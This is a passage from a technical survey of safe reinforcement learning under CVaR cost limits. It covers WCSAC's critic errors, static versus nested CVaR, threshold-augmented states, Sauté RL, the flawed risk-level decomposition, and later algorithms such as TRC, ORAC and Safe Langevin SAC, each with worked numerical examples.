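κ falls only when the predicted tail cost Γ is below the converted budget, so the Gaussian critic must have predicted an acceptable cost for a policy that was over the limit. Once κ had fallen, cost had little influence on the policy update, and training stopped making the policy safer.

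A rough calculation shows the size of the critic's error. At α = 0.5 on PointGoal, the final policy's mean cost of 37.2 is about 3.7 on the discounted scale, if cost is spread evenly over the episode. For κ to stay low, the average Γ, which includes a safety margin on top of the mean, could not exceed the converted budget of about 2.5. The critic therefore underestimated the mean cost by about a third, before counting any error in the tail. On CarButton, where the mean cost was 58.5, it underestimated the mean by more than half.

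The results at α = 1 also point to an error in the Gaussian version's estimate of the mean cost. At that setting the Gaussian version amounts to SAC-Lagrangian, so the shape of the tail can't affect it. It still ended with a mean cost of 40.4 on PointGoal, against 23.4 for the quantile version. Yang and colleagues justify the quantile critic by showing that costs on these tasks are far from Gaussian, but this can't explain the gap at α = 1. They suggest, but did not test, that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting. The experiments are good evidence that the quantile network estimated cost better on these two tasks, but they don't show how much of its advantage came from modelling the tail.

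The WCSAC paper also says in its conclusion that the safety weight κ did not update fast enough. A higher learning rate alone would not have fixed this, because κ would only have fallen faster as long as the estimate stayed below the budget.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), offers a more general explanation. It shows that algorithms that combine an adaptive weight with reused data tend to underestimate cost significantly and therefore violate their constraints. Its remedy is to allow for uncertainty in the cost estimate, which makes the policy more cautious, and then gradually reduce that uncertainty so that less reward is lost. WCSAC also combines an adaptive weight with reused data, whichever critic it uses. The quantile critic avoided the problem on PointGoal and CarButton, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will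 elsewhere.

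## Why a limit on tail cost needs memory of past cost

WCSAC has another weakness, which better cost estimates would not fix. Its policy chooses actions from the current state alone. Suppose an episode has two steps. The first costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or decline both. The state at the second step doesn't show what the first step cost. The CVaR of the episode's total cost at $\alpha=0.1$ must be at most 1.

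If the agent ignores the first cost and takes the reward with probability $q$, the total cost is 2 in a fraction $q/2$ of episodes. At least half of all episodes cost 1 or more, so the worst tenth averages $1+5q$ for $q$ up to 0.2 and 2 beyond that. Any $q$ above zero breaks the limit, so this agent can never take the reward. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward when that cost was 0 and skip it otherwise. Every episode then costs exactly 1, and the agent earns the reward half the time.

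Under an expected-cost limit of 1, an agent without memory could earn as much reward as one with memory by tossing a coin to choose its action at the second step, so the need for memory comes from the tail criterion.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a similar example with seven states and four steps, in which the agent maximises the CVaR of its reward. Every policy that ignores history scores 0.5, while one that uses it scores 0.75. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) likewise treats optimal CVaR policies as history-dependent in general.

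### Three meanings of a CVaR limit

The limit in this example applies to the cost of the whole episode, which researchers call static CVaR. Nested CVaR instead applies the measure again at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$\rho_t(s)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a)+\rho_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

WCSAC's formal requirement is different again, since it limits the CVaR of future cost from each state that the agent visits. With a budget of 25 and $\alpha=0.1$, each criterion accepts two of the following three cases and rejects the other:

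| Case | Whole-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR | Highest CVaR of future cost from any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1,000 steps is unsafe with probability 1.5%, independently | 22 | 150 | 22 |
| A coin toss picks one of two maps, which the robot can see. One always costs 20. The other has a 1% chance of a single collision that costs 200. | 29 | 20 | 20 |
| In 1% of episodes, the robot enters a trap and incurs 200 unsafe steps | 20 | 20 | 200 |

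Only a CVaR limit on whole-episode cost guarantees that the worst tenth of complete episodes has an average cost of at most 25. This limit allows a policy that sometimes enters the trap, because too few episodes do so to push that average above 25.

Nested CVaR is often much stricter than whole-episode CVaR. Over two steps, it averages cost over the worst tenth of what can follow the worst tenth of first steps, and this compounds until the episode ends. In the first case, each step contributes $0.015/0.1=0.15$, and 1,000 steps add up to 150. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested policies tend to be overly conservative and hard to interpret. But nested CVaR can also be lower than whole-episode CVaR, as in the second case, so it isn't a safe substitute. It does guarantee a limit on mean cost even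 if the true probabilities at every step are up to ten times those in the simulator. A designer who distrusts the simulator at each step may want that protection despite the lost reward.

The per-state requirement guarantees that, from any state the agent reaches, the worst tenth of continuations have an average cost of at most 25. But it does not count cost already incurred and, as the second case shows, it can miss risk that comes from the random choice of starting state.

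### Time consistency

A criterion is time consistent if a plan that is best at the start of an episode remains best when the agent later applies the same criterion to the rest of the episode. Expected cost is time consistent, but whole-episode CVaR is not. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give this as one reason whole-episode CVaR is hard to optimise.

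In the two-map example, a steady policy that always costs 21 has a lower CVaR than the original policy before the coin toss, 21 against 29. Once the robot sees its map, the original policy has the lower CVaR on either map, 20 against 21. A robot that chose the steady policy before the toss and reconsidered afterwards would therefore switch to the original policy on either map.

In the opening example, suppose an agent that had just incurred a cost of 1 applied the limit only to future cost. Taking the reward would add a cost of only 1, so the agent would take it every time, and half of its episodes would have a total cost of 2.

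Nested CVaR is time consistent by construction because it computes the value at each step from the value at the next. This makes it easy to plan with, but it doesn't measure the tail of the total cost over an episode. For a limit on harm per episode, CVaR of that total is the better match, and the agent has to remember past cost to stay within the limit.

### The tail of a single step

Some systems, such as an energy storage system or a factory machine, run without episodes. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has settled into a steady state. For a fixed threshold $v$, the objective becomes an ordinary average of the adjusted cost $v+(c-v)^+/\alpha$, which depends only on the current step, so the agent doesn't need to remember past costs.

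Their algorithm learns from one continuous run. It updates an estimate of VaR, a table of action values and the policy, with the policy changing most slowly so that the other two can adjust to it. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer to the best CVaR on average than an earlier method. The convergence result is local and holds only if the policy comes close enough to a suitable solution late enough in training.

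This criterion cannot replace a limit on episode cost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters of them. It also adds nothing when each step costs 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym. If a fraction $u < \alpha$ of steps is unsafe, the CVaR of a single step's cost is $u/\alpha$, the mean multiplied by a constant.

### Adding a threshold to the state

The agent needs only one number from the history of an episode, the cost so far. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that minimising the CVaR of total cost reduces to an ordinary decision problem with an extended state. Their method writes CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $\eta$. Once $\eta$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]$.

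Suppose the current step costs $c$ and the discounted cost from the next step onwards is $C'$. Then

$$\big(c+\gamma C'-\eta\big)^+=\gamma\Big(C'-\frac{\eta-c}{\gamma}\Big)^+.$$

After a step with cost $c$, the agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with a new threshold, $(\eta-c)/\gamma$. Without discounting, the new threshold is the original one minus the cost so far. The state and threshold together contain everything the agent needs, so a Bellman equation holds again. The designer solves the problem for all thresholds, then picks the starting threshold that gives the lowest CVaR.

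The same step restores time consistency. In the map example with $\eta=21$, the policy that risks a collision has an expected excess of 1.79 on the second map, and the steady policy has none. The robot prefers the steady policy on that map both before and after seeing it.

With a separate reward, the agent can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\kappa\Big(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]-d\Big),$$

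where $R$ is the total reward and $\kappa$ is the safety weight. For fixed $\eta$ and $\kappa$, this is also an ordinary problem on the extended state. In the opening example, $\eta=1$ and $d=1$ leave no room for any excess. After a first cost of 0, the remaining threshold is 1 and the agent can take the reward. After a first cost of 1, the remaining threshold is 0 and it has to decline.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a policy on the extended state needs no randomness when the problem has no separate reward. Randomness can still help when there is a constraint. At the fork, for example, the CVaR limit allows the policy to take the shortcut in 2.5% of episodes. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the state in the same way and obtains a policy that performs at least as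 well as any history-dependent policy.

The main practical difficulty is that, in the original form, the agent receives no cost signal until the end of the episode, when it learns the total excess. Muni and colleagues show that the method can fail in problems without a fixed end. If training starts from any bounded guess at the values, each update shrinks the guess by the discount factor, so the values converge to zero everywhere and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

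The remedy is to penalize each step for the excess it adds. Ignoring discounting, suppose the threshold is 25 and the robot takes 40 unsafe steps. The original method applies a penalty of 15 at the end, while the revised method applies a penalty of 1 at each unsafe step from the 26th to the 40th. The total is the same, but the penalty now falls on the steps that caused it. With this change, the updates converge to the right values from any bounded starting point.

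Because the threshold is continuous, they divide its range into a grid and prove bounds on the resulting error. Godbout and Durand describe threshold methods as tied to one tail fraction $\alpha$, but Muni and colleagues obtain policies for all tail fractions from a single run. One run is enough because $\alpha$ matters only when the designer chooses the starting threshold.

### Penalties for overspending

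Tracking the cost so far also makes simpler rules possible. Jiang and colleagues add this cost to the state and, in the basic version of their method, subtract $\lambda$ times the total cost from the return of any episode that exceeds the budget. With $\lambda=0$ the constraint disappears, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the agent has to stay within budget in every episode.

A finite penalty is enough for a chance constraint. Suppose the budget is 25, the best return without a constraint is 30, and the best return for a policy that always stays within budget is 20. The best policy under the penalty must score at least 20 after the penalty is subtracted, so its expected penalty can't exceed 10. Each episode over budget incurs a penalty of more than $25\lambda$, so $\lambda=4$ keeps the share of such episodes below 10%. In practice the designer doesn't know these returns in advance. Jiang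 and colleagues start with a high $\lambda$ and cut it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within budget, until it reaches a minimum.

What they call a CVaR constraint is a limit on the expected overshoot, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+]\le b$. The threshold formula with $\eta=d$ turns this into a bound on actual CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

An expected overshoot of 0.5 above a budget of 25 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 30 at $\alpha=0.1$. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 with the same expected overshoot, the designer would have to measure the overshoot above 20.

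### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for an almost-sure limit. They add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $d$ and changes after each step with cost $c$ according to

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Costs are never negative, so an agent that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. Checking that the remaining budget $z$ satisfies $z\ge 0$ at every step is therefore equivalent to checking the total cost at the end. In the ideal version, the agent incurs an infinite penalty once $z$ falls below zero. Any policy whose average penalty is finite then stays within budget with probability 1, and the agent no longer needs a safety weight.

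Algorithms can't learn from infinite penalties, so the practical version applies a large finite penalty $n$ at every step after the budget runs out. Sootla and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation holds for each finite $n$ and that the optimal values approach those of the ideal problem as $n$ grows. The guarantee is approximate for any particular $n$.

Suppose a shortcut improves the task score by 10 but exceeds the cost limit in 1% of episodes, with 100 steps remaining. If the agent receives a penalty of $n$ for each remaining step, the expected penalty, ignoring discounting, is $0.01\times 100\times n=n$, so any $n$ above 10 deters it. If the shortcut exceeds the limit in only one episode out of 100,000, $n$ has to be above 10,000. The total penalty is also smallest near the end of an episode, when few steps remain.

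The method changes the environment rather than the algorithm, so it works with PPO, SAC and other algorithms. The designer can also train one policy for a range of budgets by starting episodes with different budgets. In the opening example, the method finds the policy that takes the reward only after a first cost of 0. But it enforces an almost-sure limit and, as any such limit does, gives up reward unnecessarily if the designer can accept a small fraction of high-cost episodes.

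### Tracking a risk level

The remaining threshold can take any value within a range that depends on the task. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposed replacing it in the state with a risk level between 0 and 1. The range from 0 to 1 is the same for every task and easy to divide into a grid.

The idea is to split the tail between the possible next states. In the map example, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 0.5% that end in a collision on the second map and another 9.5% from the first. Each map occurs half the time, so the tail contains 19% of the episodes on the first map and 1% of those on the second. The overall CVaR is the average of the two maps' CVaRs at these levels, weighted by each map's share of the tail, which gives $0.95\times 20+0.05\times 200=29$.

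In general,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(C\mid s'),$$

where each $\xi(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and $\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')=1$. This is the dual form of CVaR applied one step at a time, and the risk level for the next state is $\alpha\xi(s')$. The formula is exact for any fixed policy that ignores the risk level.

Chow and colleagues used it to optimise the policy as well, by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level. Their method was supposed to find the best policies for all tail fractions at once, and several later algorithms were based on it, including one for automated driving.

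### A promise of 100 and a result of 0

The method is wrong, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Their counterexample concerns returns, so CVaR here is the mean of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of returns, and higher is better. With $\alpha=0.5$, an episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B always returns 200. In state A, the agent has three options:

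- The safe action returns 0.
- The small gamble returns −100 or 400 with equal probability.
- The big gamble can win or lose 600. A 25% chance of losing reproduces the values that Hau and colleagues report.

The table shows the average return in the tail for different splits of the tail between the two states. If A's share is 0.5, for example, the tail contains the worst half of the outcomes in each state, and the safe action gives an average return of $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 200=100$.

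| Share of the tail assigned to A | Big gamble | Safe action | Small gamble | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Lowest over all possible shares | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The true CVaR of an action is the lowest value in its column, because the tail consists of the worst outcomes. The small gamble is therefore best, with a CVaR of 50. The method of Chow and colleagues instead finds the best action for each split and takes the lowest of these actions' values, which is 100. At that split, it chooses either the big gamble or the safe action, and both have a true CVaR of 0.

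The method wrongly lets the agent choose its action after the split. The real agent has to commit to one action in state A, and the worst split then depends on that action. Mathematically, the method swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over splits, and changing the order can change the result.

A finer grid doesn't help, and Hau and colleagues show that larger stakes can make the loss arbitrarily large. For a limit on cost, the equivalent error would understate the tail, so an unsafe policy could appear to meet its budget.

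### Why the risk levels conflict

Godbout and Durand set out to explain what goes wrong inside the calculation. They compare the value that the method assigns to a policy with the policy's actual CVaR, and prove that the assigned value is never too low. The two agree exactly when the agent can give every point in an episode a risk level that meets three conditions:

- The levels at the end must match each episode's true weight in the tail.
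- The levels of the possible next states must average to the current level.
- The policy's rule must produce the action that the agent actually took at that level.

In the counterexample, the method's policy chooses the safe action in state A if the risk level is 0.5 or lower, and the big gamble if it is higher. The agent arrives in A with a level of 0.5, so it takes the safe action. Episodes through A then return 0 and those through B return 200, so the worst half of episodes all pass through A. The correct level in A is therefore 1, but at that level the policy chooses the big gamble. No assignment of risk levels can meet all the conditions.

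This conflict can't arise when a policy doesn't depend on the risk level, so the formula correctly evaluates such policies. Some policies that do depend on the level also avoid the conflict. For example, if the agent takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe action below that, the method assigns the policy its correct value of 50.

Godbout and Durand also show that no single policy of this kind can be best for every tail fraction. In the same example, the best action is the safe one for $\alpha=0.25$, the small gamble for $\alpha=0.5$ and the big gamble for $\alpha=0.75$. In all three cases the risk level in state A is 0.5, and a deterministic rule can prescribe only one action for that state and risk level. Godbout and Durand recommend training for one chosen tail fraction, although they see practical value in a state variable with a fixed range. It remains open whether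 a corrected version can reliably find the best policy for that fraction.

### Which methods survive

Hau and colleagues state that their result doesn't affect methods that add accumulated reward or cost to the state. Those methods fix the threshold before optimising the policy and never swap a maximum with a minimum. Bäuerle and Ott's approach and the version by Muni and colleagues therefore remain valid. Sauté RL is also unaffected, since it doesn't use CVaR.

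Splitting the tail also works for VaR, and hence for chance constraints. When the aim is a high return, VaR is a maximum over splits, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies. Hau and colleagues use this to optimise VaR correctly over any number of steps.

A distributional critic does not solve the problem by itself. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that common methods for choosing actions from the predicted distribution of future returns optimise neither whole-episode nor nested CVaR. WCSAC similarly scores actions by the tail of future cost from the current state, so there is little reason to expect it to find the best policy under a whole-episode limit, even with a perfect critic.

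Policy-gradient methods can avoid the decomposition by measuring the tail over complete episodes and adjusting the policy directly. But they need many episodes, and Muni and colleagues point out that most of these methods are limited to policies that depend only on the current state. In the opening example, such a method could measure CVaR exactly and still never earn the reward, unless the designer added the first cost to the state.

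## Later algorithms that constrain the tail

Most of WCSAC's successors leave the memory problem unsolved and fix other parts of the method. Some change how the policy is updated or how the agent explores, while others change the signal used to set the safety weight or the risk measure.

### Choosing policy steps by their predicted CVaR

Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, attribute some of WCSAC's problems to its adaptive weight. If the early policy far exceeds the cost limit, the weight can grow so large that the final policy is overly cautious. Their method, trust-region CVaR (TRC), has no such weight. At each update, it predicts the CVaR of policies in the trust region, which are those close enough to the current policy for the prediction to be reliable. It then takes the step that gains the most reward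 while keeping the predicted CVaR within the limit. CPO works the same way with mean cost.

TRC predicts the mean of the discounted episode cost, $J_C$, and the mean of its square, $J_S$. It computes the standard deviation from these as $\sqrt{J_S-J_C^2}$, then applies the same Gaussian formula as WCSAC.

Both means are over all starting states, so the variance includes differences between those states, which WCSAC's critic leaves out. The earlier robot incurs a cost of 100 on one map in ten and nothing on the others. Ignoring discounting, WCSAC's average estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ is 10 and TRC's is about 63. The true CVaR is 100, and TRC's remaining error comes from assuming a Gaussian distribution.

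The original TRC learns only from fresh episodes. Off-policy TRC also reuses episodes from older policies, written $\mu$. To predict the mean cost of a candidate policy $\pi'$, it uses

$$J_C(\pi')\approx J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A_C(s,a)\right],$$

where $A_C$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the current policy's average from that state. A similar formula predicts the squared cost. The ratio corrects for actions that the older policies took too often or too rarely, but it doesn't correct for the states they visited. Kim and Oh therefore shrink the trust region as the current policy moves away from the stored data. In their setting, the largest permitted step is 0.001 when the current policy matches the data. It falls to about 0.0004 when the two are 0.001 apart and to less than 0.0001 when they are 0.01 apart, all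 measured as KL divergence.

They also prove an upper bound on the true CVaR of the new policy, assuming Gaussian costs. The practical algorithm drops the bound's error terms because they would make the steps too small, so the proof doesn't guarantee that each new policy is safe.

The experiments use $\alpha=0.125$. For a Gaussian cost, CVaR at this fraction equals the level that 5% of episodes exceed, so the CVaR limit is also a 5% chance constraint. For other distributions, it guarantees only that fewer than 12.5% of episodes go over budget.

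Kim and Oh trained a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation and then tested it on a real obstacle course without further training. Over ten episodes, neither version of TRC had a violation or came within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, though ten episodes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. CPO had a failure. They did not test WCSAC on the real course because its policy left the robot stuck at the start in simulation.

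Off-policy TRC with $\alpha=1$, which limits only the mean, scored about as well as the version with $\alpha=0.125$, which limits the tail. The tail version had fewer violations during training on three of the five simulated benchmarks. Much of the advantage over WCSAC therefore seems to come from the trust region, and less from the tail criterion.

Two later algorithms continued this line. Safe distributional actor-critic (2023) kept the trust region and limited the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this measure isn't coherent. A change that only lowers cost can raise the measure, as an earlier example showed.

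A 2024 method extended the approach to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions. An outer search chooses the thresholds, which turns the risk into an ordinary expectation, and an inner search finds a policy for it. McCarthy and colleagues built this linear form of risk into WCSAC for their larger experiments because the original WCSAC can fail to reach a policy that meets its limit in complex tasks. In a small maze, however, the linear version never found the solution.

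### Safe routes that a cautious agent never tries

That maze, GuardedMaze, shows how caution can prevent an agent from learning. Two routes lead to the goal. The short one usually has a cost of 2, but the cost rises to 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard. The long one always has a cost of 4 and earns less reward because it takes more steps. The cost limit is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

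If the guard is present in 10% of episodes, the short route has a mean cost of 3.8, so a limit on the mean allows it. Its CVaR is 20, so the long route is the right choice under the tail criterion. But an agent that takes neither route also meets the limit, because it incurs no cost.

Errors in the critic make this third outcome likely. If the critic underestimates the cost of a route, the agent takes the route, observes the true cost and corrects the error. If the critic overestimates the cost, the agent avoids the route and collects no data that could correct the error. A tail criterion makes this worse because it judges a route by its highest predicted costs, which are the least reliable part of the prediction on unfamiliar routes. McCarthy and colleagues believe that WCSAC gets stuck because it overestimates the cost of the long route, although the success rates they report don't test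 that explanation directly.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) collects data with a separate exploration policy. It trains several cost critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. For each quantile of future cost, it takes the critics' average and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation. The mean of the resulting tail quantiles is an optimistic CVaR, $\hat\Gamma$. For reward, ORAC adds a multiple of the disagreement instead.

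Suppose two critics estimate the tail cost of the long route at 4 and 8. Their average of 6 is over the limit, but subtracting two standard deviations gives 2, so the route looks worth trying. If both critics estimate 20 for the guarded route, the standard deviation is zero and the estimate stays at 20. ORAC's estimate is thus optimistic where the agent lacks knowledge, but it still counts known randomness in full.

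The exploration policy also adjusts the safety weight for each state and action:

$$\bar\kappa=\max\big(0,\ \kappa-(\bar d-\hat\Gamma)\big).$$

With $\kappa=1$ and a limit of 5, the weight is 0 on the long route and 16 on the guarded one. ORAC shifts the centre of the policy's action distribution towards high optimistic reward and low weighted cost. The shift is bounded and shrinks to zero over training. ORAC trains the policy it deploys as WCSAC does, without the optimism.

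McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times:

| Guard present in | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% of episodes | 0% | 30% | 80% |

*Share of training runs that found the long route.*

SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in every run, which a limit on the mean allows. The rates are rough because each cell has only ten runs, but the difference is in the same direction in both rows. The maze also contained a small bonus reward to encourage exploration of the long route, which helped even ORAC.

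The gains were smaller on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the result doesn't depend on a single hidden route. With a limit of 10 and $\alpha=0.5$, ORAC's tail cost on PointButton was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9, with similar returns. At $\alpha=0.25$ both exceeded the limit, and ORAC exceeded it by more. In a simulated building that has to stay at a comfortable temperature through random power cuts, both algorithms met a limit of 720 at $\alpha=0.05$, and ORAC's return was about 8% better.

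ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it learns, because it deliberately sends the agent into unfamiliar states, some of which will be dangerous. OQ-SAC, whose results appeared earlier alongside those for lower mean budgets, is a 2026 variant of ORAC.

### Setting the weight from realised costs

WCSAC uses its critic's risk estimate twice: to choose actions and to set the safety weight. An underestimate therefore makes dangerous actions look acceptable and also lowers the penalty on them, which is how the weight came to collapse in the PointGoal and CarButton experiments. Keswani and colleagues break this link in Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic. Their algorithm keeps a window $W$ of recent episode costs and updates the weight with

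$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \kappa+\eta_\kappa\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-d\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta_\kappa$ is a learning rate.

If the critic estimates the tail cost of every action at half its true value, the new rule can compensate. It keeps raising the weight while the measured tail is over budget, and doubling the weight cancels the error. But if the critic's estimates don't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, no weight will correct the policy.

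The window also holds costs of complete episodes, so it includes risk from the starting state, and the budget needs no conversion to a discounted scale. The drawback is delay, because the window still contains episodes from earlier policies.

Keswani and colleagues prove that the CVaR of a window gives a signal at least as large as its mean. For the erratic policy with a budget of 25, the mean of a representative window lowers the weight in proportion to 15, while its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ raises the weight in proportion to 75. This result concerns the direction and size of one update and doesn't show that the final policy will be safe.

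A second theorem bounds the fraction of episodes whose cost exceeds the CVaR limit. It assumes that costs beyond VaR follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, with a tail at least as heavy as an exponential one. Under this assumption, at most about 37% of the episodes in the tail exceed the limit, which is about 18% of all episodes at $\alpha=0.5$, the value used in the experiments. The printed theorem uses the opposite convention for the tail fraction, so readers need to convert the fraction before applying the theorem.

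"Langevin" refers to random noise that the algorithm adds while training an ensemble of reward critics, which keeps the critics from all learning the same errors. This noise made the cost critic's quantiles unstable, so Keswani and colleagues trained that critic with an ordinary optimiser.

They compared six algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost budget of 25. Their algorithm had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, tying with WCSAC on one of them. On the walking task Walker2d, it averaged a cost of 5.1 and a return of 3,004, while WCSAC averaged a cost of 29.1 and a return of 2,705. On PointGoal, WCSAC had the lower average cost, 3.2 against 16.9, but the new algorithm had twice the return.

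These are mean costs, so they don't show whether the worst episodes improved. The argument for using realised costs is good, but the experiments don't isolate their effect, because the comparison changes the reward critics and the safety weight together. The ablations vary the optimiser, the number of critics and $\alpha$, but none replaces only the source of the weight. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every algorithm ended above the limit.

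### An exact relaxation for risk per step

Lagrangian methods use an adaptive weight to solve a relaxed version of the original problem. For most CVaR constraints, nobody has shown that the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original. Lee and colleagues prove that the two solutions match, but for a different notion of risk.

They apply the risk measure to single steps instead of whole episodes. Imagine stopping the robot at a random time, with early times more likely because of discounting, and recording the harm $v(s,a)$ at that moment, such as its speed. Their constraint limits the CVaR of this number. Written with a threshold $t$, it becomes

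$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau\Big(t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(v(s_\tau,a_\tau)-t\big)^+\Big)\right]\le\frac{d_v}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_v$ is the limit on harm per step. For a fixed $t$, this is an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a modified cost, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can handle it. The same holds for other optimized certainty equivalents.

The result concerns strong duality, which means that optimising over the policy first and the weight second gives the same value as the reverse order. For a fixed $t$, strong duality holds if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. To include the choice of $t$, Lee and colleagues assume that the best threshold lies in a convex set with more than one point, and that Slater's condition holds at every point in the set. The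 relaxation then has the same optimal value as the original problem. With neural-network policies, the difference between the two values is small if the networks can represent nearly every policy.

In practice the designer doesn't know that set and has to search for a good $t$, and the search may end outside it. It is still unknown whether the order of all three choices can be swapped without this extra assumption. Even when the optimal value is exact, the policy found at the optimal weight may still violate the constraint, as in the earlier example of two equally scored routes.

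The drawback of this theory is that the constraint no longer describes bad episodes. It is sensitive to rare, severe steps, which suits a speed limit. But when every step has a cost of 0 or 1, the criterion reduces to a multiple of the mean, like the other single-step measure discussed earlier. It then cannot distinguish the steady policy from the erratic one, because both have the same share of unsafe steps.

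Lee and colleagues compared their method with PPO that had no constraint at all, on four tasks with the Point robot. Their agents had zero cost on each:

| Task | PPO cost | PPO return | Return with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Each figure averages the last ten episodes. On Button the constrained agent kept only about a tenth of the return, so it may have avoided most of the task. Since harm in these tasks is 0 or 1 at each step, the experiment shows the effect of a strict limit on mean cost more than that of a tail measure. The method is also slow, because every change to the threshold or weight requires a new, nearly optimal policy.

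### Ten useful episodes in a hundred

Methods that measure CVaR from complete episodes avoid trusting a critic's tail, but they use very little of their data. Let $\eta$ be the VaR of episode cost. The gradient of CVaR with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\eta)^+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

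An episode with a cost of $\eta$ or less contributes zero to the update, so at $\alpha=0.1$ the agent learns directly from only about ten episodes in a batch of 100. In Safety Gym, collecting those ten episodes takes 100,000 steps.

Tangri and Calliess measure the noise in estimates of CVaR and its gradient by relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With $N$ episodes, both relative variances scale as $1/(\alpha N)$. Lowering $\alpha$ from $0.1$ to $0.02$ therefore requires five times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Hou and colleagues cite this noise as one reason to avoid direct CVaR gradients.

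Counting violations directly is worse once a policy is fairly safe, because the relative variance is then proportional to $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the actual probability of going over budget. As the policy gets safer, the agent has fewer violations from which to learn how to keep avoiding them. If $p$ is 2%, about 13% of batches of 100 episodes contain no violations.

A distributional critic partly avoids this problem because it trains on every stored step. However, it must then extrapolate to costs that are rare in its training data, which leads to the errors already described. More data still helps reduce violations. When Kim and Oh raised the batch size of off-policy TRC from 2,000 to 10,000 steps on a navigation task, total violations during training fell from about 85,000 to 28,000, but return also fell, from 17.1 to 14.6.

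### Three substitutes for a direct tail estimate

Three methods from 2026 try to avoid estimating the tail directly. Cantelli constrained policy optimization, by Tangri and Calliess, uses the mean and variance of episode cost. *SteinGate*, by Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, compares observed costs with a distribution that the designer considers safe. BCPPO, by Hou and colleagues, penalises disagreement between cost critics.

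These algorithms constrain different quantities. The last column shows each constraint applied, with $d=25$ and $\alpha=0.1$ where relevant, to the policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and zero otherwise. That policy's CVaR is 10.

| Method | What it controls | Kind of quantity | Verdict with exact statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli | Mean plus three standard deviations | Upper bound on tail probability and tail mean | Rejects: the value is 96 |
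| SteinGate | Mean risk score of cost, capped at the budget | Proxy for the probability of a violation | Accepts if the safe distribution allows 0.1% of violations |
| BCPPO | Mean cost, with a penalty for critic disagreement | Mean, plus a proxy for lack of knowledge | Accepts: the mean is 1 |

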